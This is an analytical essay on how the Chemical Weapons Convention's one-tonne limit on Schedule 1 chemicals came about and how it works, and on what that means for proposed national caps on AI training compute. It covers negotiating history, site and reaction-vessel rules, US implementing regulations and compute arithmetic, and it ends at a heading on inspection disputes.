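# The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals as a model for national caps on AI training compute

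## The treaty, the chemicals and the idea of a compute cap

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. Members may still make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals on its lists, such as the nerve agent sarin and the blister agent sulfur mustard, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and defence against chemical attack. Each member's total of these chemicals may not exceed one tonne. Several draft agreements on artificial intelligence would set a similar ceiling on the computing power used to train the largest AI models. Whether a fixed national ceiling can be applied to computing power depends on whether anyone can count it, whether a fixed number stays meaningful as technology changes, and how much civilian demand the limit would obstruct.

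### The ban and the organisation that oversees it

The Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees it. The OPCW (2023) counted 193 member states and four countries outside the Convention: North Korea, Egypt, South Sudan, and Israel, which has signed but never ratified. *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, gives the same total.

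Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the OPCW, forbids each member "under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. A member may not make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. It must also destroy the chemical weapons and chemical weapons factories it owns, along with any chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory. The treaty has no end date and allows no reservations to its articles. A state can leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

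Members declare their relevant sites, chemicals and plans to the OPCW, and its staff, the Technical Secretariat, inspect sites to check these declarations. A member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, and the OPCW investigates alleged uses of chemical weapons. For most of its history, the OPCW's largest task was to watch states destroy the chemical agents they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes in total. That work finished in 2023, and the focus has since moved to preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The one-tonne limit belongs to this preventive side of the treaty because it governs the small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals that states may still lawfully make.

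In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told its annual conference that members had left about 20 million euros unpaid, roughly a quarter of the year's budget, so she had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. This account comes from a single news agency report, TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack* (2026).

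### When a chemical counts as a weapon

The Convention defines chemical weapons largely by purpose, because a ban on a list of poisons would have been easy to get round. Many chemicals that can kill also have ordinary uses, and chemists can invent new ones. The definition covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It also covers precursors, the ingredients that react to form these toxic chemicals. Toxic chemicals and precursors count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for an allowed purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals also count, even when a state stores them apart from the chemicals.

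The treaty allows four groups of uses, called "purposes not prohibited": peaceful activities such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine; protective purposes, meaning defence against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Chemicals on the strictest list may be used only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

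Specialists call this approach the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Convention sets out the permitted purposes and doesn't define a weapons purpose. A chemical meant for any other purpose is a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. Chlorine has many industrial uses and is on none of the treaty's lists, but a shell filled with it is a chemical weapon. The treaty lets police hold tear gas for riot control but bans its use as a method of warfare.

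A rule based on purpose alone would be hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot observe intentions. The treaty therefore requires the type and quantity of a chemical to be consistent with its purpose, a requirement the OPCW calls the principle of consistency. A defence laboratory holding a few grams of sarin could plausibly say it needs them to test gas detectors, but one holding fifty tonnes could not. Amounts in between require judgement, and two governments could reasonably disagree about how much sarin a detector programme needs.

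The one-tonne limit adds a number to that judgement. No purpose can justify holding more than a tonne, and smaller stocks must still pass the purpose test, so a state with half a tonne of sarin and no credible research or protective programme to account for it is also in breach. A cap on computing power would start without such a test. No treaty sorts the purposes of AI training into allowed and forbidden ones, and the arithmetic that trains a model to predict the shapes of proteins is much the same as the arithmetic that trains a general-purpose chatbot. Unless its drafters agreed on such a sorting, the cap would have to rely on quantity alone.

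### What puts a chemical in Schedule 1

The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine how closely the OPCW monitors them. Schedule 1 is the strictest and the only one with the one-tonne limit. The treaty gives guidelines for deciding which chemicals belong on it. States must take these guidelines into account, but the treaty assigns them no scores or weights.

One consideration under the guidelines for Schedule 1 is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. A chemical without such a history can still qualify if it poses a high risk to the treaty on any of three grounds. Its structure may closely resemble that of a toxic chemical already in Schedule 1, and it can be expected to have comparable properties. It may be lethal or incapacitating enough, and otherwise suitable, to serve as a weapon. Or it may be a precursor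 for the final single stage of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical. Another consideration is whether the chemical has little or no use for purposes the treaty allows.

Schedule 1 lists the nerve agents sarin, soman, tabun and VX, the sulfur mustards, the nitrogen mustards and the arsenic-based lewisites. It also lists two natural toxins, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from cyanobacteria, and a few precursors. Many entries describe a family of molecules by its chemical structure and name one or two members only as examples. The entry that contains sarin and soman covers every other compound with the same skeleton and the specified side groups, so a small change to the molecule does not take it off the list. States can also add entries, and some additions took effect in June 2020.

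Some Schedule 1 chemicals have peaceful uses. Doctors treat certain cancers with milligram quantities of a nitrogen mustard. Saxitoxin has medical and diagnostic uses, and the treaty relaxes its notice rules for transfers of 5 milligrams or less for those purposes. A tonne is a very large allowance compared with these needs.

Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard agent and as a solvent in inks. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons or could help to make them, and that industry may produce in large commercial quantities, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Judged only by commercial production, frontier AI training (training the most capable models) looks more like a Schedule 3 activity, because companies do it to make products they sell.

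### What training compute measures

During a training run, chips process data and repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. This takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOP that a chip performs each second.

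Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the largest known training run on its list used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The online publication Transformer equates 10²⁷ FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years, so training Grok 4 would take the same laptop about 15 million years. These figures are outside estimates. Developers often treat the true number as proprietary, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Where a company discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI has inferred a language model's training compute from the model's scores on standard tests.

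The largest runs have probably grown since Grok 4. The page of *My picture of the present in AI*, on the web forum LessWrong, carries an estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, a 2026 model from the company Anthropic, and the arithmetic shows where such numbers come from. It starts from 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they can perform 4 × 10²⁰. Real training keeps chips busy for only part of the time, and the estimate assumes 40 per cent. Three months is a little under 8 million seconds:

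4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10⁶ s ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Another LessWrong page, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure, 1.3 × 10²⁷, as probably applying to Mythos 5. Both are informal guesses based on assumed hardware, and they would change in proportion to the assumed number of chips or length of the run. The calculation also counts operations on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that chips handle faster than the 16-bit format common in earlier training, so a FLOP is a less uniform unit than a gram.

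Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, usually the first large run, a model learns to predict text. Post-training is the further training that follows, and it includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a user. Training and inference overlap, since reinforcement learning needs the model to produce a great many attempts and much of the work is therefore inference.

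Developers also use compute on experiments before they settle on a final training recipe. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* excludes these experiments from "training compute" and counts only a model's final run. By that definition, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. With experiments included, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five of the largest developers use, separates research, training and inference. Anyone drafting a legal cap would have to decide which of these to count.

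### Reporting thresholds, per-run limits and national caps

A law can attach very different duties to a compute figure, and the mildest is a duty to report. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission. The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the company must also test it and report incidents. The company may still train the model, or one a hundred times larger.

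A per-run limit forbids any single training run above a certain size. If a government sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a company may not do a run of 2 × 10²⁷, but it and each of its competitors may do ten runs of 9 × 10²⁶. The rule therefore limits the size of individual models but not the country's total training compute. It also needs a firm definition of a run. Without one, a developer could stop just below the limit, save the model, and continue training it under the name of post-training.

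A national compute cap limits the total training compute used in one country in a given period. If the cap is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, five runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or fifty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would use it up. A developer gains nothing by splitting a large run into smaller ones, because the total stays the same. However, the government has to track every run the rule covers, across all developers, and decide who may train when the allowance runs short. A country could also combine the national cap with a per-run limit, since the cap alone would permit a single run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

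The one-tonne limit applies to a state's total Schedule 1 chemicals, whichever laboratories hold them. It caps both what the state has at any moment and what it acquires in a year. Only the annual cap has a direct counterpart in training compute, because an inspector can weigh sarin until someone uses or destroys it, but a floating-point operation is over as soon as the chip has performed it. The trained model remains, and its owner can copy it and run it as often as the available chips allow without using any more training compute.

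## What the one-tonne rule says

The limit comes from Part VI of the Verification Annex, a technical appendix as binding on members as the Convention's main articles. Part VI deals only with Schedule 1 chemicals. Its first twelve paragraphs set out who may have these chemicals, how members may trade them and where they may make them. The remaining twenty cover declarations and inspections.

### The four conditions

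The tonne appears in paragraph 2, alongside two conditions that have no number in them. In the treaty text that the OPCW publishes, a member may not produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use Schedule 1 chemicals unless all of these conditions hold:

- The member applies the chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Their types and quantities stay strictly within what those purposes can justify.
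- The total amount at any given time is one tonne or less.
- The total amount that the member acquires in any year, through production, withdrawal from chemical weapons stocks and transfer, is one tonne or less.

The holdings limit (one tonne at any time) and the annual limit (one tonne acquired in a year) are separate, so a state can break either one without breaking the other. Both apply to the combined weight of all Schedule 1 chemicals. A state with 600 kg of sulfur mustard and 500 kg of sarin is therefore over the holdings limit. Toxicity doesn't affect the total, so a kilogram of a listed precursor counts as much as a kilogram of VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents.

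Acquisition here includes production, transfers from other member states, and withdrawals from chemical weapons stocks. Withdrawal let a state that was destroying an old arsenal keep some of the agent for purposes such as testing gas masks. Little is left to withdraw now that all declared stocks have been destroyed.

Stocks below one tonne must still pass the purpose test. At the smaller production sites, the treaty requires inspectors to check that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". At a state's main site, where the amounts can be largest, the inspectors' stated aim is only to confirm that the state has declared its production correctly and that the total does not exceed one tonne. The state must still justify its quantities there, but the treaty does not explicitly instruct inspectors to test that justification.

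Part VI also bars members from making, keeping or using the chemicals in a country outside the Convention. A member may send them only to another member, for the same four purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must normally notify the Technical Secretariat at least 30 days before a shipment.

### The two limits in kilograms

Suppose a state starts the year with 400 kg of Schedule 1 chemicals, makes 500 kg in March and imports 200 kg in June. It acquires 700 kg that year, which is within the one-tonne annual limit. To stay within the one-tonne limit on holdings as well, it must use at least 100 kg before the June import.

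| Event | Acquired so far this year | Held, if it uses nothing | Held, if it uses 100 kg in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 kg | 400 kg | 400 kg |
| March: makes 500 kg | 500 kg | 900 kg | 900 kg |
| May | 500 kg | 900 kg | 800 kg |
| June: imports 200 kg | 700 kg | 1,100 kg | 1,000 kg |

If the state uses nothing, it breaks the rule in June. If it uses up 100 kg in May, it reaches exactly one tonne, which is lawful. Using the 100 kg in July would be too late, because the state would already have held 1,100 kg for several weeks.

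A report of the year-end stock alone would miss that breach, so each declared production site must also report the largest quantity it stored at any time during the year. The sum of these peaks is an upper bound on what the sites held together at any one time, since one site may peak in February and another in September. A sum below one tonne shows that the declared sites stayed within the limit, but if the sum is higher, someone has to compare the dates to establish whether there was a breach.

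The treaty defines consumption as converting a chemical into another chemical through a reaction. Burning sarin or breaking it down with an alkali therefore reduces a state's stock, but diluting it in a solvent does not, because the sarin is still there.

The annual limit counts everything a state acquires during the year, without subtracting what it uses or exports. A state that makes 100 kg a month for eleven months and uses up each batch before starting the next never holds more than 100 kg, but it has acquired 1,100 kg and broken the limit. A state that makes 900 kg, exports 500 kg and then makes another 200 kg in the same year holds only 600 kg, but it has also acquired 1,100 kg.

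Each limit blocks something the other would allow. With only an annual limit, a state could make 900 kg a year for five years and hold 4.5 tonnes. With only a holdings limit, it could make many tonnes a year if it used them up quickly, and its staff would gain practice in military-scale production.

Official summaries sometimes blur the two limits. One sentence in the British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* applies the tonne both to the national total "produced at any given time" and to a calendar year. Read literally, the sentence covers only production, so a state with 900 kg already in store could make another 900 kg. The treaty would require that state to use up or export at least 800 kg as it did so.

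Paragraph 2 does not define "year". If the annual limit follows the calendar, a state could acquire one tonne in December and another in January. The holdings limit makes this much less useful, because the state would have to dispose of the December tonne before acquiring the January one.

A national compute cap would have no holdings limit to back up the annual limit. Under a cap of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP per calendar year, a developer with the whole national allowance could start a run in October, finish it in March and use 10²⁸ FLOP, twice the annual cap. Drafters could prevent this by applying the cap to any twelve consecutive months or by adding a per-run limit.

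### Where a state may make the chemicals

Paragraph 8 generally requires all production to take place at a "single small-scale facility," but the next few paragraphs make exceptions for smaller sites.

| Type of site | Number per state | Permitted purposes | Production per year | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | One | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | No separate figure; the national limits apply | Yes |
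| Additional protective facility | One | Protective | Up to 10 kg | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | No fixed number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg per facility | Yes |
| Small laboratory | No fixed number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g per facility | No |

The state must approve every site in the table except the small laboratories. A country could have dozens of approved pharmaceutical sites, and all their output would count towards its one-tonne limit. One hundred such sites, each making the full 10 kg, would use up the annual limit.

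Protective work has the tightest rules on location. A state may make chemicals for this purpose at no more than two sites, and small laboratories may not make any for it. The treaty gives no reason, but a plausible one is that defensive testing uses the same agents as weapons research, often in military hands, so it would be the easiest way to disguise a weapons programme.

Medical research and protective work can be hard to tell apart. A university chemist who makes 20 g of a nerve agent to study how it damages cells is doing medical research. If the same chemist makes it to test a mask filter, the work is protective and must be done at one of the two permitted sites. A project to develop an antidote could fit either description.

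#### The limits on reaction vessels

The single small-scale facility must also limit the size of its reaction vessels, the containers in which the chemicals react. No vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. A site could therefore have five vessels of 100 litres or twenty of 25 litres. Ordinary laboratory glassware of 5 litres or less does not count towards the total.

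These limits would do little to restrict production without the treaty's ban on production lines set up for continuous operation. In a continuous process, ingredients flow in while the product flows out, so even a small vessel can produce a large quantity over time. In batch production, workers fill the vessel, run the reaction, empty it and start again, so the vessel's volume limits how much they can make in each batch.

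The vessel limits still do not guarantee that a site stays under a tonne. If a site used the full 500 litres to make one 50 kg batch a week, it would produce 2,600 kg in a year. Inspectors therefore need to check how often the site ran its equipment and what it produced, as well as the size of the vessels. The volume limits keep production slow, and inspectors can verify them with a tape measure and an equipment list.

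The vessel limits matter because of an exemption in Article II. The article classes almost any plant built or used since 1946 to make Schedule 1 chemicals as a chemical weapons production facility, which members must destroy. It exempts plants that can make less than one tonne a year, and it exempts the single small-scale facility whatever its annual capacity. Without the restrictions on that facility's vessels and on continuous production, a state could have built a large factory, called it the single small-scale facility and kept it.

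A compute treaty could similarly limit both the number of chips at approved sites and the FLOP they perform. Training runs day and night, without the pauses between batches in chemical production, so the chip limit would slow anyone down only if it were far below the number of chips in a modern data centre.

### Undeclared amounts and the national total

Small laboratories declare nothing to the OPCW and receive no routine inspections. Their chemicals still count toward the one-tonne limit, because paragraph 2 applies to a state's total and makes no exception for small amounts. A state's declared total can therefore be lower than the amount it holds.

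The shortfall from laboratory production is small. A hundred laboratories making 99 g each would produce 9.9 kg in a year, about 1 per cent of a tonne, and it would take more than 10,000 to reach the full tonne. The exemption limits a laboratory's annual production but not its stocks, which could build up slowly. If those hundred laboratories kept everything they made for ten years, they would have 99 kg between them. This could matter to a state already near the limit, but it would not let a state with no other production assemble a tonne unnoticed.

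A hundred grams of nerve agent could still kill many people. The exemption makes sense for a treaty about national arsenals, and it leaves national law and laboratory security to guard against a single thief or rogue chemist.

The reporting of stocks has a larger gap. Part VI requires declarations from sites that produce Schedule 1 chemicals, but not from sites that only store or use them. Suppose a state's single small-scale facility sends 300 kg to an army test range. The facility must declare the shipment, the recipient and the purpose, but Part VI does not require the range to report how much it still has at the end of the year. The OPCW could add up the shipments and assume that the range had used none of the material, but this would give only an upper bound that becomes less useful each year.

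Other checks might uncover an undeclared stock without measuring the total. OPCW inspectors who visit a declared American plant also look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that applies the treaty to industry. A challenge inspection might find such chemicals elsewhere.

A compute cap would also need a reporting threshold, and a similar calculation could test whether that threshold was safe. If the cap were 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year and runs below 10²⁴ FLOP were exempt, it would take more than 5,000 exempt runs a year to match the cap. Thousands of modest training runs in one country are much easier to imagine than ten thousand nerve-agent laboratories, so drafters would have less room to set a generous exemption.

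### How the United States applies the rule

The Convention binds governments, so each government has to turn Part VI into duties for its own companies and universities. In the United States, Congress passed an implementing law in 1998, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security) issued detailed rules, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, in 1999.

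The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) summarises American companies' duties on Schedule 1 work, which are declarations, approvals, inspections and trade controls. Companies do not each receive a share of the tonne, and a quota system would add little as long as civilian sites work in grams or a few kilograms.

#### Duties for companies and laboratories

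Companies may not make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes. A presidential directive of December 1999 put the Defense Department in charge of both protective sites the treaty allows. The current rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, do allow companies to import the chemicals for protective work, in justified quantities and with advance notice.

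A company or university that plans to make more than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes must submit a technical description of the site at least 200 days before it starts. The treaty requires the government to give the OPCW 180 days' notice, which leaves officials about 20 days to check the description and forward it. The approval process is fairly light, since the site then counts as approved unless the Bureau objects within 30 days.

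Once the site is running, it files one declaration on the past year and another on its plans for the next. It reports, to the nearest gram, what it made, used, stored and sent elsewhere in the country, along with the listed precursors that went into production. It must include any Schedule 1 chemical on the premises, even one it bought. If the types or quantities change, it has 15 days to correct its declaration.

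Laboratories that make 100 g or less need no approval and file no production declarations. This closes a small gap in the treaty, which exempts sites that make less than 100 g and starts the next tier above 100 g, but leaves out sites that make exactly 100 g. The threshold doesn't apply to trade, so anyone who imports or exports almost any amount must give the Bureau 45 days' notice and report the shipment again after the end of the year.

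#### What counts as production

The American rules also define production of Schedule 1 chemicals more broadly than the treaty does, which affects the count. Under the treaty, production means forming a chemical through a reaction, while extraction is only processing. Someone who extracts ricin, which forms naturally in castor beans, could therefore argue that they have produced nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* prevents this argument by counting the extraction and isolation of a Schedule 1 chemical as production.

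The same definitions cover chemicals that exist only partway through a manufacturing process, provided they are stable enough to isolate. A company must count such an intermediate even if the plant normally converts it straight into something else.

*Schedule 1 Information and Forms*, a handbook for companies on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, says to count only the weight of the Schedule 1 chemical in a mixture, so a litre of solvent containing 2 g of sarin counts as 2 g. US regulations treat a mixture as containing no Schedule 1 chemicals if they make up less than 0.5 per cent of it and are present only as unavoidable by-products or impurities, but Part VI contains no such percentage.

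The rule spares ordinary manufacturers from reporting unwanted traces, but a small percentage of a large output can still weigh a lot. If a plant made 500 tonnes of a product containing 0.4 per cent of a Schedule 1 chemical as an impurity, it would have produced two tonnes of that chemical, twice the national limit, and would report none of it. This example is hypothetical, and recovering the impurity could be difficult, but it shows that a national total depends on definitions that each government may write for itself.

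Companies also have to recognise which chemicals the rules cover. When asked in 1999 to list every one by its registry number, the Bureau of Export Administration replied that the three schedules covered at least 25,000 chemicals, by conservative estimates, and that any list would soon be out of date. A qualified chemist has to compare each chemical with the families the schedules describe.

#### Adding up the American total

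The Commerce Department cannot check the American total on its own. Its Bureau of Industry and Security says its regulations exclude sites belonging to the Defense and Energy Departments, and those of any other federal agency that opts out. The civilian figures therefore leave out both protective sites, including the only one in the country that may make more than 10 kg a year. The military follows separate rules on acquiring Schedule 1 chemicals, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.65* (2020). Someone has to add the military and civilian amounts together to know whether the United States is within the one-tonne limit. The State Department is the natural choice because it sends American declarations to the OPCW.

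## How negotiators settled on one tonne

Diplomats negotiated the Convention in Geneva, at the Conference on Disarmament (called the Committee on Disarmament until 1984). The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted the idea of a ceiling in their own talks between 1976 and 1980. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, an American report on those talks, lists points that the Soviet delegation had accepted. These included treating "super-toxic" chemicals, the most lethal group, differently from less toxic ones, and limiting, in principle, the quantity of super-toxic chemicals allowed for protective purposes. Two papers from the early 1980s put the limit at one tonne.

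### Two proposals with the same figure

The USSR's *Basic provisions of a convention on the prohibition of the development, production* (1982), which Moscow submitted to the Geneva committee that July, would have let each state have a "minimal" quantity of super-toxic lethal chemicals for permitted purposes, and never more than one metric ton. The ceiling applied both to what a state had available and to what it acquired each year, so the proposal already contained both of the treaty's present limits.

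In February 1983 the United States set out its position in *Detailed Views of the Contents of a Chemical Weapons Ban* (United States, 1983), usually known by its document number, CD/343. It wanted the quantity for protective purposes to be "as low as possible" and never above one metric ton. The two governments proposed the same number, but as a limit on different things.

| | Soviet proposal, July 1982 | American proposal, February 1983 |
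|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | One metric ton per state | One metric ton per state |
| Chemicals counted | Super-toxic lethal chemicals | Super-toxic lethal chemicals and their key precursors |
| Purposes counted | All permitted purposes, including industry, research and medicine | Protective purposes only |
| Production | One specialised facility "of appropriate capacity" | One specialised facility, with an agreed limit on capacity |
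| Transfers to other members | Allowed, with notification | At most 100 g in any 12 months |
| Inspection of the facility | Possible, for example under an agreed quota | Mandatory, at an agreed level |

Under the American proposal, nerve agent that a university made for medical research would not have counted towards the tonne. The final treaty applies the limit to all permitted purposes combined, which is closer to the Soviet version, but it also counts some precursors, as the United States had suggested.

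A 1984 Soviet government text, reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, repeats the limits of one ton for each state and one facility to make it.

### The reasons on record

Neither government showed how it had arrived at one tonne. The American paper ties the allowance to protective purposes, but it contains no estimate of how much agent a state needs to test masks, detectors or antidotes. The Soviet papers contain no estimate of the amount needed for any purpose, and they do not argue that a tonne is too little to matter in war.

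According to the Soviet text of 1984, keeping production in a single facility would "ensure the most effective monitoring". This is a good reason to have one site instead of twenty, but it doesn't explain the one-tonne limit, since inspectors could also monitor a single site that made five tonnes a year.

*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the negotiations from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, comes closest to giving a rationale. It explains that the draft treaty set thresholds above which nobody could justify making certain chemicals for permitted purposes. Production above a threshold could then count as weapons manufacture. Such a threshold only has to be higher than any plausible legitimate need and much lower than a useful arsenal. Half a tonne or two tonnes might have worked about as well, and the negotiators may have picked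 a round number from a wide acceptable range.

This is an inference that the proposals neither confirm nor rule out. The two delegations may also have discussed the figure privately in the 1970s, which would explain why both proposed it.

### From proposals to treaty text

The United States presented a full draft treaty, CD/500, on 18 April 1984, according to the legal database vLex's account of that year's session. That year the conference also agreed on the structure of a shared preliminary draft. Delegates called it the "rolling text" because they kept revising it as they reached agreement.

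By August 1989 the rolling text contained the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals. Bernauer describes the questions still open on the single facility, and the limit is not one of them. Delegates had yet to settle several deadlines, the frequency of inspections, a model agreement between the OPCW and the host state, and the size of the reaction vessels.

The vessel limits came out of a longer argument about capacity. A plant that makes no nerve agent today may be able to make a great deal next year, so negotiators wanted states to declare what their plants could produce as well as what they did produce. An American proposal led to a method for calculating the most that a plant could practically make in a year. But the result depended on the manufacturing process, and after several years the conference still had not agreed on a definition of capacity. For the single facility, negotiators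 avoided the problem by limiting how the plant operates and how much its vessels hold, both of which an inspector can see. Delegates had proposed maximum volumes of 1, 10 and 100 litres per vessel, and the final treaty uses the largest.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (CD/CW/WP.400/Rev.1, 22 June 1992) also uses one tonne for purposes other than the Schedule 1 limit. It already exempts plants from destruction if they can make less than one tonne a year. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility also covers plants for some chemicals outside Schedule 1 that could serve as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. By 1992 the drafters were using one tonne as a general dividing line between small-scale work and possible weapons production. This fits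 the idea that they chose it as a convenient boundary rather than deriving it from the needs of mask testing.

### Why the treaty allows smaller sites

In CD/500 the United States argued that limiting all production to one site was unrealistic and would interfere too much with civilian industry, especially pharmaceutical companies. It asked for permission to make laboratory quantities at other government-approved sites for research, medical or protective purposes. Sweden was willing to consider extremely limited production of this kind. The Socialist Group, which included the Soviet Union and its allies, opposed it.

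The Socialist Group began to change its position in 1987 and 1988. Its first exception was to accept that nitrogen mustard, a cancer treatment, could come from other sites. The talks then moved on to small amounts of other Schedule 1 chemicals, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the compromise between themselves. The conference recorded their agreement in the spring of 1989 and added a more developed version to the rolling text later that year.

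The compromise created the treaty's two tiers of smaller sites, one for sites making up to 10 kg a year and one for laboratories making less than 100 g. Bernauer identifies the United States as one source of the 10 kg figure but reports no calculation behind either threshold. The United States also proposed a limit of 10 g a year for a category of "ultra-toxic" chemicals, probably toxins such as ricin, but the final treaty has no such category.

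Delegates found it harder to agree on the smallest laboratories. The United States saw no need for governments to approve them or for international inspectors to visit. In Western countries, companies and universities did much of the research in such laboratories, and governments worried that inspectors would hinder it or expose commercial secrets. In most socialist and non-aligned countries, the state controlled such research anyway. The Soviet Union wanted every laboratory declared and approved, but did not ask for systematic inspections. Intrusive checks at this scale would have amounted to verifying that nobody was developing a new weapon, and many countries doubted that inspectors could do that. The final treaty's exemption for small civilian laboratories is close to what the United States had wanted.

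Protective work remained more tightly controlled. In 1989 delegates were still considering whether to allow a state one small protective laboratory, several, or as many as 20. They had dropped a proposal to allow protective production at the 10 kg sites. The final treaty instead allows one additional protective site, with a 10 kg limit, and no small protective laboratories.

### Whether a tonne is militarily small

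A tonne is tiny compared with the old arsenals. If all 193 members held the full amount, their combined 193 tonnes would be about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that states declared and later destroyed.

In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to begin destroying their stocks without waiting for the wider treaty. The United States (1990) sent the text to the Geneva conference that month. The agreement, which never entered into force, would have reduced each country's stockpile to 5,000 tons. Each government was therefore prepared to keep, for a time, 5,000 times as much agent as the rolling text allowed for research and protection.

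The harm one state could do with one tonne is a better measure of the danger than the 193-tonne total, because no single attacker would control the total. The US Senate argued about this in April 1997, when it was deciding whether to approve the Convention. Opponents wanted to keep the United States out until the President could certify, with high confidence, that the country could detect within a year the illicit production or storage of a single tonne, which they treated as a militarily significant amount.

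A speech printed in the Congressional Record (1997) replied with testimony from General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and with figures from past wars and military studies:

- Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without altering the course of their war. At 30 tons a month, one tonne would have lasted about a day.
- Studies for the US Defense Department had found that an enemy would need several hundred to a thousand tons to disrupt American military logistics seriously.
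- The American stockpile was about 30,000 tons.

An army also needs munitions to carry the agent, facilities to handle it and trained troops. Even Richard Perle, a critic of the treaty, had testified that possessing lethal chemicals was not enough to give a state a military capability. The Senate approved the treaty the next day without the opponents' condition.

The speech argued for ratification, and its logistics estimate concerned the American armed forces, which have masks, detectors and protective clothing. A tonne would be far more dangerous to people without this equipment. Shalikashvili accepted that a single ton could have a real political effect, especially in a terrorist attack on unprotected people.

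The American paper of 1983 gives a sense of the potential harm. It defined a super-toxic lethal chemical as one with a median lethal dose, the amount expected to kill half of those who receive it, of no more than 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight when injected under the skin. The paper also gave a separate threshold for inhalation. For a person weighing 70 kg, the injected dose is 35 mg, even for the weakest chemical that meets this test:

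1 tonne ÷ 35 mg = 1,000,000,000 mg ÷ 35 mg ≈ 29 million doses

Most of the agent from a shell or a sprayer never reaches anyone, so no attacker could deliver a tonne that efficiently. But the calculation shows that a tonne is small only by the standards of war between prepared armies.

Shalikashvili declined to name a militarily significant quantity, saying it depended on the objective, the weather, the terrain, the agent, the means of delivery and the target's defences. The one-tonne limit is easier to defend as a rough order of magnitude than as a precise line. One tonne is, by the Pentagon's estimate, several hundred times too small to disrupt a major military campaign, so an error of a few hundred kilograms in a state's accounts would not change the military balance. A compute cap would need a similar margin to tolerate comparable errors.

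### The dispute over inspection

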